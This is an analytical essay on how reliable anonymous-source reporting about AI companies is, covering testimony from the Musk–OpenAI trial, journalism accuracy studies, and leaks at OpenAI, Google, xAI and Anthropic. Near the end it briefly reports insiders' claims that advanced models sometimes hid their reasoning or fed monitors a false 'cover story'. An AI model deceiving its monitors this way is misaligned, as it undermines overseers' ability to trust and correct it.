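Nothing in the later testimony appears to support the story of the letter. Sutskever was both chief scientist and a director, so he would have known about the research and should have received any letter to the board. In his deposition, he attributed the dismissal to a view he had held for at least a year and said that departures from the board had finally made it feasible. Toner and McCauley described incidents that had accumulated over a long time. The lack of testimony about a letter is some evidence against the story, because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had strayed from its mission, and a warning from its own scientists about a threat to humanity would have greatly helped their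 case. It is not proof, because witnesses answer only what lawyers ask and the public has only parts of the depositions.

The claim that a letter from researchers about Q* was a key development before the dismissal is probably wrong, though some researchers may still have written to a director about it. Reuters had met the usual standard of two sources, but readers should have been cautious because the letter was missing and no one would say they had written, sent or read it.

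### Oaths, exhibits and interests

Lying under oath is a crime, but a sincere witness can still be mistaken. Piedmont Exedra reported Campbell as saying that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would disband the superalignment team, which it had already dissolved in May of that year. Either she misremembered or the reporter compressed her answer. News reports of a trial can also be wrong when the witness is clear. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives, but a Reuters story carried by Khaleej Times reported that she said this about Altman. Reuters' version is much more likely, because she also complained that Altman made contradictory statements.

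Cross-examination revealed more about the quality of the evidence than the oath did. A reporter who protects a source cannot let the other side question that person in public. Eddy questioned Sutskever and established within minutes which events in his memo he had witnessed. If he had been an unnamed source in 2023, readers would have known him only as "a person with knowledge of the board's deliberations," and his account of the GPT-4 Turbo review would have looked first-hand.

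Exhibits are even better evidence than testimony because they do not depend on anyone's memory. In a text exchange from the weekend after his dismissal, Altman asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." OpenAI's lawyers also showed Musk documents that contradicted his testimony, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). Press reports were harder to use in court. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to bring up the New Yorker's profile while questioning Altman, the judge quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew. The likely reason is the hearsay rule, since nobody can cross-examine an unnamed person quoted in a magazine.

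Lawyers can also stop witnesses from answering. In October 2025, Sutskever's lawyer told him not to reveal the value of his OpenAI stake, and he didn't. At the trial, he said it was worth about $7 billion. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* notes that this put him among OpenAI's largest known individual shareholders. The stake makes his criticism of Altman more credible, because he stood to lose money if Musk won. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, "Because I don't know who else it would be." On the other hand, he now runs his own AI company, as does Murati.

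Other witnesses had ties that newspaper readers might never have learned about. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Brockman acknowledged owning about $30 billion of OpenAI's shares. Eddy's questions pointed to links between Toner and Anthropic through a charity connected with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the most supportive of the directors when Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger with OpenAI on the weekend after the dismissal. He did not know which side had approached the other. This gives OpenAI a reason to question Toner's motives that is unrelated to Q* or GPT-4, but it doesn't show that she was wrong about Altman's candour.

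Musk had the largest conflict of interest. He presented himself to the jury as a champion of AI safety while owning xAI, which would gain if OpenAI had to unwind its commercial structure (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). OpenAI (2025) had argued in an earlier court filing that he left because the other founders refused to give him control or merge the laboratory into Tesla. Under questioning, he conceded that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", including at xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Campbell, his own side's witness, agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

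Musk had the money to bring out true facts, whatever his motives, but his lawyers chose the witnesses and topics that suited his case. They paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour to testify about how nonprofits should behave. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was giving an opinion about a hypothetical. Sutskever, whose memo had made the accusation, had already sworn that he did not know whether the review took place.

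### A verdict about a deadline

On 18 May the nine jurors unanimously rejected Musk's claims after deliberating for about two hours. They found that he had sued too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). Musk called it a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

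OpenAI won the case, but there was no finding on whether Altman had been honest or whether the company's safety reviews were sound. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors never reached the question of whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders betray the charity, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by hiring away its staff. Even a full verdict might have revealed little about safety, because the jury could have decided the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment without working out whether anyone had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo.

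The filing deadline made the testimony about 2022 and 2023 even less relevant. Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Microsoft's test in India, Altman's conversation with Murati about the safety board, and Altman's dismissal all came later, so the jurors could reach their verdict without deciding whose account of these events to believe.

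## Research on the accuracy and credibility of unnamed sources

The Musk trial tested a few anonymous claims, chosen by lawyers. Journalism researchers have worked with much larger samples. Some have studied whether news stories are accurate, and others whether readers believe them. People often mistake studies of whether readers believe stories for evidence about accuracy.

### Asking the people in the story

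The oldest way to measure the accuracy of a published story is to ask someone named in it to point out errors. In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota mailed 1,000 items from three Minneapolis newspapers to people they mentioned. He got 591 back, and 46% had errors, according to a table of such surveys by Jonathan Stray, who writes about data and journalism. In the later surveys in Stray's table, the figure ranges from 41% to 61%.

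Scott Maier ran the largest of these surveys in 2005, with 3,287 replies about stories in 14 American newspapers. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl repeated it in Europe in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (2012). Respondents found factual errors in 48% of the American stories, 60% of 504 Swiss stories and 52% of 154 Italian stories, though only 15% of the Italians replied. Most of the errors were minor. In the American sample, misquotation was the most common error, at 21% of stories, and factual errors had an average severity of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

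These surveys provide very little evidence about unnamed sources. The researchers traced people through telephone directories and internet databases, so they could hardly have found sources who weren't named. The method would also miss the most important error in an anonymous story, because a source who told the reporter something false would mark the published version correct. In the American survey, people blamed misinformation from the source for about 1% of the flawed stories, but that figure depends on sources reporting their own misinformation.

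Maier also found that newspapers ran corrections for 23 of 1,220 stories in which people had found factual errors, Slate reported. The lack of a correction to a newspaper story about OpenAI is therefore very weak evidence that the story was right.

### Following anonymous claims to an outcome

A better test is to check anonymous claims against what later becomes public. Ahern and Sosyura did this in *Rumor Has It* with 501 takeover rumours that newspapers published between 2000 and 2011, 92% of them from anonymous sources. They counted a rumour as accurate if the target received a public bid within a year, and 167 (33%) met that standard.

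The 33% figure probably understates how often the sources were telling the truth. Two companies may hold real talks that collapse before anyone announces a bid, and about half of the articles were openly speculative and did not report that talks were under way.

Ahern and Sosyura found no link between a source's anonymity and a rumour's accuracy. But only about 40 of the rumours had a named source, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy. Some of those named sources were also market analysts and fund managers, who may have known less than an anonymous banker.

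Other features did predict accuracy. Rumours came true more often when the article gave a price, listed possible bidders or said that talks had begun, and less often when it used many words like "maybe" and "appears". Reporters were more accurate if they were older, had a journalism degree or specialised in the target's industry. Dennis Berman of The Wall Street Journal was right about 15 of his 24 scoops. The odds that a rumour would come true were 1.65 times as high when the company did not have one of the world's most valuable brands. Ahern and Sosyura suspect that newspapers accept weaker stories about companies their readers have heard of.

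Central banks are a closer parallel to AI companies, since a small group argues in private and then announces a decision. Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder (2023), in *Anonymous Eurosystem leaks*, studied 368 leaks about monetary policy from the euro area's central banks between 2002 and 2021. The leaks were more frequent when policymakers were likely to disagree, and they often pointed away from the policy markets expected. They usually did not move market interest rates closer to the eventual decision, whereas policymakers' on-the-record statements tended to. Ehrmann and colleagues conclude that the leaks probably reflect minority views and that traders would be better off ignoring most of them.

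This finding is about prediction. A policymaker who is losing an argument may describe it truthfully to a reporter and still give traders the wrong idea of who will win.

### What readers believe

In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of U.S. adults said journalists' use of unnamed sources was acceptable only in special cases, 15% said it was always acceptable, and 18% said it never was.

In experiments on credibility, researchers show people versions of a story that differ mainly in their sources. Pjesivac and Rui (2014) did this with 620 people in the United States and China. In both countries, people rated stories with only anonymous sources as less credible than stories with identified sources.

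Duncan, Culver and colleagues got more mixed results with a political story. They varied whether the source was named, whether the story quoted the source directly, and the source's political connection to the story. Each change had little or no effect by itself, but in combination they affected how credible people found the story. Anonymity may therefore matter to readers mainly when something else about the source bothers them. *Same Scandal, Different Standards*, a 2021 experiment, had 591 participants read about a whistleblower's accusation. The details they thought journalists should reveal depended on how their own ideology related to the publisher and to the person accused.

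Brechner's *Study: Citing records in news stories increases credibility* (2025) reports the newest of these experiments. The 1,210 US residents who took part found a story more credible and informative when it attributed its information to public records than when it cited academic experts, social media or no source. Citing social media was no better than citing no source. Brechner promotes access to public records, so the result supports its cause, but the readers' preference is sensible.

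These experiments measure how much readers trust a report, not whether it is accurate. The researchers keep the information the same and change the label, so the version that readers trust more is no more likely to be true.

Traders behave differently from the people in most of these experiments. Ahern and Sosyura found that a takeover target's share price rose more on the day of publication when the rumour came from an anonymous source, although these rumours were no more accurate than others. The central-bank leaks moved interest-rate contracts 15% to 30% more than policymakers' public statements did. Perhaps traders assume that anyone who insists on anonymity has inside knowledge, and readers of a story about an AI company could make the same mistake.

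### How often newspapers use unnamed sources

Newspapers have used unnamed sources for decades. Matt Duffy and Ann Williams measured how often front-page stories in The New York Times and The Washington Post used them over five decades. The share was about 25% in 1958, almost half in 1978, and about 25% again in 2008, according to Poynter (2011).

iMediaEthics' *NYT, Wash Post Use Fewer Anonymous Sources Now than 40 Years Ago* reports that the two newspapers gave a reason for anonymity in fewer than 10% of cases before 2008 and in just over 25% in 2008. The Times later said that its use of unnamed sources had fallen by 30% in the months after it tightened its rules in 2016. According to iMediaEthics' *New York Times Says Anonymous Sources have Dropped 30%*, that figure came from the newspaper's own periodic searches.

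The Post, Fortune and the Times did well by this measure in their 2024 coverage of OpenAI, since each explained why its sources wanted anonymity. These explanations help readers guess at a source's motive, but they don't show how the source got the information.

### Iraq's weapons

Before and after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, The New York Times published a series of stories suggesting that Saddam Hussein had, or was seeking, weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors never found stockpiles of these weapons. On 26 May 2004, the newspaper's editors published a note reviewing the failures in that coverage.

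Many of the stories relied on Iraqi exiles and defectors who wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam. Reporters looked for confirmation, and the editors wrote, in a passage quoted by the blog Some Bits, that the exiles' accounts "were often eagerly confirmed by United States officials convinced of the need to intervene". Those officials later acknowledged that they had sometimes fallen for misinformation from the same exiles. A reader would have seen a defector and a government official agreeing, when the official may only have been repeating what defectors had told the government.

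In PBS's *The New York Times WMD Coverage*, Tom Rosenstiel, who ran a research project on journalism, described "a closed circle" in which the reporters had often checked claims with friends of the original source or people friendly to it.

Officials sometimes supported their claims by citing newspaper reports that had themselves relied on officials. On 8 September 2002 the Times reported that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, relying heavily on officials in the Bush administration. The same day, Vice President Dick Cheney cited the article on television as evidence of Iraq's nuclear ambitions. The claim came from the administration both times, though viewers might have thought the newspaper and the vice president had reached it independently. Most weapons experts disputed the claim.

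In April 2003 the Times reported claims that an unnamed Iraqi, described as a scientist, had led American weapons hunters to startling discoveries. The editors admitted in a 2004 note (The New York Times, 2004) that the paper had never followed up on whether he was reliable. Judith Miller, who wrote or co-wrote 10 of the 16 stories at issue, said in her defence that she had reported the intelligence available from sources inside and outside government.

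Better sources existed at the time. The New York Review of Books described a loud prewar dispute among intelligence analysts over information from the exile leader Ahmed Chalabi and defectors linked to him. Little of this dispute reached the press. The Times ran some stories that cast doubt on the weapons claims, but it buried them inside the paper. Its public editor, Daniel Okrent, observed in *Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (The New York Times, 2004) that the editors' note apologising for burying stories on page A10 was itself printed on that page.

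### What a second source adds

An example with invented numbers can show how much less reliable reports are when their sources share an origin. Of 300 claims about an AI company, 100 are true and 200 are false. Each insider has a 50% chance of telling a reporter that a true claim is true, and a 10% chance of asserting a false one, by mistake or out of spite.

One insider would then assert 50 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones, so a claim from this insider is true 50 times out of 70, or 71% of the time. A second insider who learned the facts separately would assert half of those 50 true claims and a tenth of those 20 false ones. That leaves 25 true claims and 2 false ones, so a claim with both sources is true 93% of the time.

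If both insiders heard the claim from the same colleague and repeat whatever that colleague says, the second will assert all 70 claims that the first did, so the probability stays at 71%.

Readers seldom know which of these situations they are in, so they have to allow for both.

| What supports the claim | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% |
| One insider | 71% |
| Two insiders with the same informant | 71% |
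| Two insiders, with a 50% chance that they share an informant | 77% |
| Two insiders, with a 10% chance that they share an informant | 88% |
| Two insiders who learned of it separately | 93% |

If there is a 50% chance that two insiders share an informant, the probability that their claim is true is 77%, below the midpoint between 71% (a shared informant) and 93% (separate informants). Two insiders who learn things separately rarely make the same false claim, so nearly all false claims with two sources come from pairs who share an informant. Even a small chance of sharing therefore lowers the probability noticeably.

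The table also assumes that the reporter asked only the people in the story. Suppose the reporter instead asked ten insiders, all with separate knowledge, and published any claim that at least two of them made. About 99 of the 100 true claims would pass, but so would about 53 of the 200 false ones, because asking more people makes it more likely that two will support a false claim. Only 65% of the published claims would then be true, a lower share than if the reporter had asked just one insider and published that person's claims. A careful reporter would consider the insiders who did not support the claim, but news stories rarely mention them.

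### What carries over to AI companies

No published study appears to have measured how often anonymous reports about AI companies turn out to be right. The claims that OpenAI or a witness later confirmed cannot be used to estimate an accuracy rate, because they are not a random sample. They could be checked because of a lawsuit, a leak or a company's decision to respond.

A researcher could repeat the merger study with AI companies. Reporters often cite unnamed people on when a model will launch or how much money a company is raising, and the public eventually learns both, so the researcher could check which reporters have good sources. The results would be less useful for judging reports of safety disputes, because those disputes seldom have a public outcome and a source who knows a model's launch date may know nothing about its safety tests.

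If the merger findings apply to AI companies, a story like Fortune's account of GPT-4o, which mentions nine days of testing and names the executive who refused more time, is more likely to be accurate than Reuters' report of a letter about an unspecified danger to humanity. Stories about OpenAI in general would also warrant more scepticism, because few companies attract more readers.

The central-bank study fits the AI stories in one respect, since many of the insiders, such as the superalignment researchers and the staff who wanted to delay o1, had lost an argument. People in that position probably overestimate how many colleagues agree with them. But these sources were mostly describing past events, and losing an argument doesn't make someone less able to report facts such as how many days a test lasted.

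The greater worry is that two sources may have heard the story from the same person. Few people at an AI company know the facts of a given dispute, and they talk to one another, which is how the story about Y Combinator ended up in Sutskever's memo. For two colleagues on the same team, a 50% chance of a common informant seems more realistic than 10%. They can also share a grievance, which may lead both to exaggerate even if each saw the event.

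Confirmation from a source with the opposite motive is therefore strong evidence. An OpenAI representative, for instance, confirmed what three critics had told The Washington Post about GPT-4o's one-week test. The three critics can be treated as a single insider in the example, with 50 true claims and 20 false ones. If the representative would confirm half of the true claims but only 1% of the false ones, that leaves 25 true claims and 0.2 false ones, so confirmation raises the probability that a claim is true from 71% to 99%.

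## Which disputes reach the press and which do not

Many safety disputes never reach a reporter. Kahn and colleagues reported in Fortune that Mira Murati refused to delay GPT-4o, and their source mentioned that she had sometimes delayed earlier launches because safety teams wanted more time. Fortune mentioned those delays only as background to the GPT-4o dispute, which the cautious side lost. Anyone who knew OpenAI only through leaks would underestimate how often its safety staff won.

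### Why people talk to reporters

Employees who win an internal argument have little reason to call a reporter, and many of those who do call have lost one. Some have since joined or founded a competitor. Jan Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, both left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, and Ilya Sutskever started his own company. Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI earlier. According to a book by the journalist Karen Hao, cited in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025), the Amodeis described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse".

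Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company, so its founders and staff gain when OpenAI looks careless. That is a reason to check their claims, but a job at Anthropic doesn't show that a critic is insincere, since someone who sincerely believed OpenAI was unsafe would probably also move to a company that seemed safer. Critics can also have mixed motives. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders neglected safety and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part.

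William Savitt, who led the cross-examination for OpenAI at the trial, similarly implied that Elon Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in control, according to Axios.

Owning valuable shares mostly keeps insiders quiet, because a damaging story can cost them money. It can also raise a suspicion peculiar to AI, that staff who warn about a terrifyingly powerful product are really advertising it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a widely read warning about human extinction, tried to rule out this motive. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his equity vested, and had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

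Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's main competitor. This probably did not influence him much, since his warning covered the whole industry and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. But readers know about the equity only because he spoke under his own name. If he had been an unnamed source, a newspaper would probably have described him as "a former Anthropic researcher", which would have been accurate but would not have disclosed the equity.

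Confidentiality agreements also affect what people say. Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, wrote in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) that he had favoured emotionally intense moments, partly because he remembered them best and partly because telling them did not break the spirit of the agreements he had signed. Former employees who follow the same rule will tell the public more about what working at a company felt like than about what its tests found.

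### How companies limit leaks

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the Journal's report was itself based on a leak from unnamed sources.

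OpenAI confirmed the dismissals and said in a statement to CBS News that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It also said that its safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust. But OpenAI did not indicate what kind of information the researchers had shared (Riley, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, 2026), so outsiders cannot judge whether they gave away a trade secret or evidence of a danger.

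OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for alleged leaking, The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the situation. Both had worked on safety, and Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever. The reporters could not say what the men were accused of leaking. According to NDTV, Aschenbrenner later said on a podcast that his "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback.

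By these accounts, neither Aschenbrenner nor the three researchers in 2026 lost their jobs for talking to the press. But that would hardly have reassured colleagues who were thinking of calling a reporter. California's whistleblower law probably would not have helped the three researchers, since it does not cover reports to an outside safety organisation.

Meta dismissed far more people. In February 2025 a spokesperson told Quartz that the company had fired roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information and expected to fire more. Its policy forbade leaks "no matter the intent". *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information* (Shibu, 2025) reports that memos and recordings of internal meetings had recently reached the press. The dismissals did not stop every leak, since Reuters published Meta's internal rules for chatbots less than six months later.

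One person familiar with the matter told The Information that OpenAI also has a tool for tracing leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives the text of a news article to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The system looks for files or channels that contain the published facts and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

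If the tool works as described, the most useful sources are the easiest to identify, because fewer people could have supplied a detail such as "nine days" of testing than a general complaint that testing felt rushed.

Such a search works best when few people know each fact. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, described "tenting", a system that limits who can work on or learn about a project (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, only staff whom the company has formally "read in" may discuss the project, and this has frustrated some teams.

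OpenAI reportedly tightened its security faster after it suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of using ChatGPT's output to train a competing model. This is a reasonable motive, and Aschenbrenner himself had complained that OpenAI did too little to protect its secrets. But a safety researcher without access to a restricted project may never learn there is anything to object to. Two sources who do have access are also more likely to have learned a fact from the same briefing rather than independently.

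### Publishers' deals and a lawsuit

Several news organisations that published these stories have contracts with OpenAI, most of which let the company use their articles in ChatGPT. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

| Outlet | Relationship with OpenAI | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Licensing agreement, July 2023 | Before the board crisis |
| The New York Times | Lawsuit, December 2023 | A month after the board crisis, six months before its story about the hacker |
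| Financial Times | Licensing agreement, April 2024 | A year before its story on testing time |
| The Wall Street Journal | Agreement with its owner, News Corp, May 2024 | Four months before its story on GPT-4o |
| Vox and The Verge | Agreement with their owner, Vox Media, May 2024 | A week after Vox's second story on exit agreements |
| The New Yorker | Agreement with its owner, Condé Nast, August 2024 | 20 months before its article on Altman |
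| Axios | OpenAI money for new local newsrooms, January 2025 | Before its 2026 stories |
| The Washington Post | Content partnership, April 2025 | Nine months after its story on GPT-4o |

These dates make it hard to argue that OpenAI bought silence. The Financial Times, the Journal and the New Yorker published damaging stories after the contracts were in place. The Post and Vox published theirs before they had any deal to disclose, although Vox Media must have been close to signing. The Times covered the board crisis before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit cannot explain that coverage.

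News outlets vary in whether they disclose their ties to OpenAI. AP normally ends its stories about the company with a sentence on their agreement, and the Journal mentions News Corp's. The Times disclosed its lawsuit in the story about the hacker. Axios did not disclose OpenAI's funding in its report on Musk's testimony, even though the report concerned OpenAI's conduct and a rival's attack on it. The report gave both sides' arguments, and the omission does not make it wrong, but Axios should have told readers about the funding. A contract might also discourage an editor from pursuing a story, and outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

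### Google and Google DeepMind

Some of the earliest reports of this kind concerned Google, which opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023 under pressure from the success of ChatGPT. On 7 April The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. The newspaper drew on 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft and on internal documents. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who ran the group responsible for the review, had changed the reviewers' document to play down the risks.

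Bloomberg followed on 19 April with a story based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former Google workers. Before the launch, one employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar". Another had found that its advice on scuba diving could get someone killed.

Gennai, responding under her own name, told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the document and added more risks. She said senior leaders, not she, had decided to go ahead with a limited experimental release. Google had already told the public that Bard was an experiment that could make mistakes. The stories added that Google's own reviewers had advised against releasing it.

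This is stronger evidence than in most of the stories about OpenAI, because the reporters had documents as well as many sources, and the manager at the centre of the dispute confirmed that she had edited the review. Comparing the two versions would show whether she softened it.

Reports from inside Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, have mostly concerned matters other than safety. In August 2024 Time reported on a letter in which nearly 200 of its employees urged Google to end its contracts with military organisations. Unlike anonymous interviews, a signed letter shows how many people agreed with it. Google replied that its contract with the Israeli government did not cover sensitive or classified military work.

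In April 2025 seven current and former research scientists told the Financial Times that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and could delay important papers on generative AI for six months. One unnamed employee said DeepMind had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look hostile to OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind, also unnamed, denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. The company said its policies still allowed its teams to publish.

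The complaint resembles one from OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, told Goldman (2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. He said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Outsiders can easily miss disputes like these because the evidence is a paper that was never published.

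### xAI

In February 2026, xAI lost two cofounders and at least six other researchers within a few weeks, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). The count came from the employees' public posts. One of the cofounders, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety, and his farewell post thanked Musk.

Two former employees gave The Verge a harsher account. One said that many staff had become disillusioned with the sexual content made by Grok, xAI's chatbot, and with its lack of safety standards. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. The claim that Musk had deliberately pushed for a less restricted model was the most important new information, because it would mean that Grok's behaviour was intended.

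*Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* notes that at least one of the two had left before that month's departures, so that person could have known about them only from former colleagues. "Zero safety" is also an exaggeration if taken literally, since xAI had published a risk management framework the previous August. But the complaint about weak safeguards has support beyond these two people's accounts, because users had made more than a million sexualised images with Grok, including some of real women and children.

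Musk said that some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to work faster. He told staff, "What matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026), and divided the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and software run by AI agents. None of the four is devoted to safety. He told critics that safety is everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). That can work if each product team takes on that work, but it leaves nobody whose main job is to object to a launch.

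### Anthropic

Reporters seem to have published little about safety disputes inside Anthropic before 2026. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company counted that community among its closest allies for most of its history. This changed in the months before it went public in November. By October, Curi was writing about dissent among leading researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026).

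Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety at the centre and wanted AI companies to compete on safety. The claim about culture is so general that the reply hardly contradicts it, and no document could prove or disprove it.

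Four days earlier, Mills (2026) had published a more specific report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates" told Mills that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false "cover story".

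Mills did not say how many of the two dozen sources worked at each company, and some who described the debate worked at neither, so readers cannot tell from the story whether the worry is equally common at both. The headline also went further than the article. It called the models "too powerful to ever release", but some insiders in the article thought the problem was fixable.

Anthropic did not deny the debate. Its spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", a fair objection to one of the proposals, and that the company had delayed the start of training on a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman and Anthropic's head of alignment had already spoken publicly about the dangers of moving too fast, so the main thing the article added to the companies' public statements was the staff's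 disagreement.

### The companies' case against their unnamed critics

Companies often reply that a few unhappy people give a partial picture. Responding to Fortune's story about GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI said that turning from an unknown laboratory into a global company "requires growth and adaptation". It told Goldman that it agreed "rigorous debate" about the risks of AI was crucial. On this view, an argument over a launch date shows that staff are free to disagree, even though one side must lose.

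Vendrov, who was not criticizing anyone in particular, warned that he was describing "the experience of one guy in a junior role" and had very little idea what was happening at Anthropic overall. Most unnamed sources probably see only a little more, but newspapers seldom print such a warning about them. The objectors may also have been wrong. In 2024, prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought the fear of catastrophic AI was overdone, although LeCun worked for Meta and so had an interest of his own.

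But OpenAI's answer holds only if people who lose an argument stay and can win the next one. Kokotajlo said that of about 30 people who had worked at OpenAI on the safety of human-level AI, only about 16 were left by August 2024. He described those who left as "individually giving up", without coordination. He had left in April and still had friends there, so the figure was probably second-hand, but he gave it under his own name and OpenAI could have corrected it. Five weeks later Kahn and colleagues wrote that nearly half of OpenAI's "safety researchers" had resigned. This claim was broader than Kokotajlo's, which did not cover people working on the safety of current products.

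Some current employees were glad about the departures. They told Kahn and colleagues that they hoped for less conflict now that coworkers they considered too academic, or too worried about safety to release anything, were leaving. These employees were also unnamed, and nobody knows how many there were. Their comments support OpenAI's case by showing that the critics did not speak for everyone, but they also show how conflict within a company can decrease without the company becoming safer.

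### Why so many of the stories concern OpenAI

OpenAI may have had more disputes than its competitors, more people willing to talk about them, or more reporters asking. These causes multiply. In a hypothetical case where OpenAI had only twice as many disputes as a rival, it would get eight times as many stories if its staff were also twice as likely to reveal each dispute and reporters were twice as likely to pursue it.

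Some evidence for the first explanation does not depend on leaks. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, and former directors and executives later described under oath how far trust had broken down. No other leading AI company is known to have had a similar crisis. But the number of disputes at a company is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because a company where nobody has the job of raising objections will have few arguments to leak. There have been far fewer press reports of safety disputes at xAI than at OpenAI, yet even Musk's witness Rosie Campbell rated OpenAI's approach to safety above xAI's.

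The second explanation has better support, because stories tend to follow departures. Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left in 2024, the year the company released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. Both of The Verge's sources on xAI had left, as had at least three of the five people who spoke to Nolan about Anthropic. Former employees cannot be fired, and a competitor may already have hired them. But disputes often cause departures, so this evidence does not rule out the first explanation.

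Attention from reporters is harder to measure, and nobody appears to have published a count of how many cover each company. Some reporters specialize in OpenAI, and The Information has one who covers Meta. The timing of reports suggests that attention affects which disputes reach the press. The reports about Google came within weeks of Bard's launch, those about xAI came in the month that Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced it was buying xAI, and Nolan's article on Anthropic came nine days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Such events attract reporters, but they also put staff under pressure and so cause disputes.

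Repeated coverage of the same disputes makes the imbalance look larger than it is. In 2025 two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a long compilation of concerns about the company. The press had already reported much of it, but the compilation still led to new headlines about those disputes.

Insiders' willingness to talk probably explains most of the difference in coverage up to 2025, though OpenAI's fame also contributed. Anthropic is the best evidence for this. Its staff presumably disagreed about safety before 2026, but the public heard little about it until people began to leave and the company's old allies turned against it. Google DeepMind may now have similar unreported disputes. Mills notes that researchers from Google, in particular, have resigned over safety after years there, and they could describe arguments that no newspaper has yet reported.
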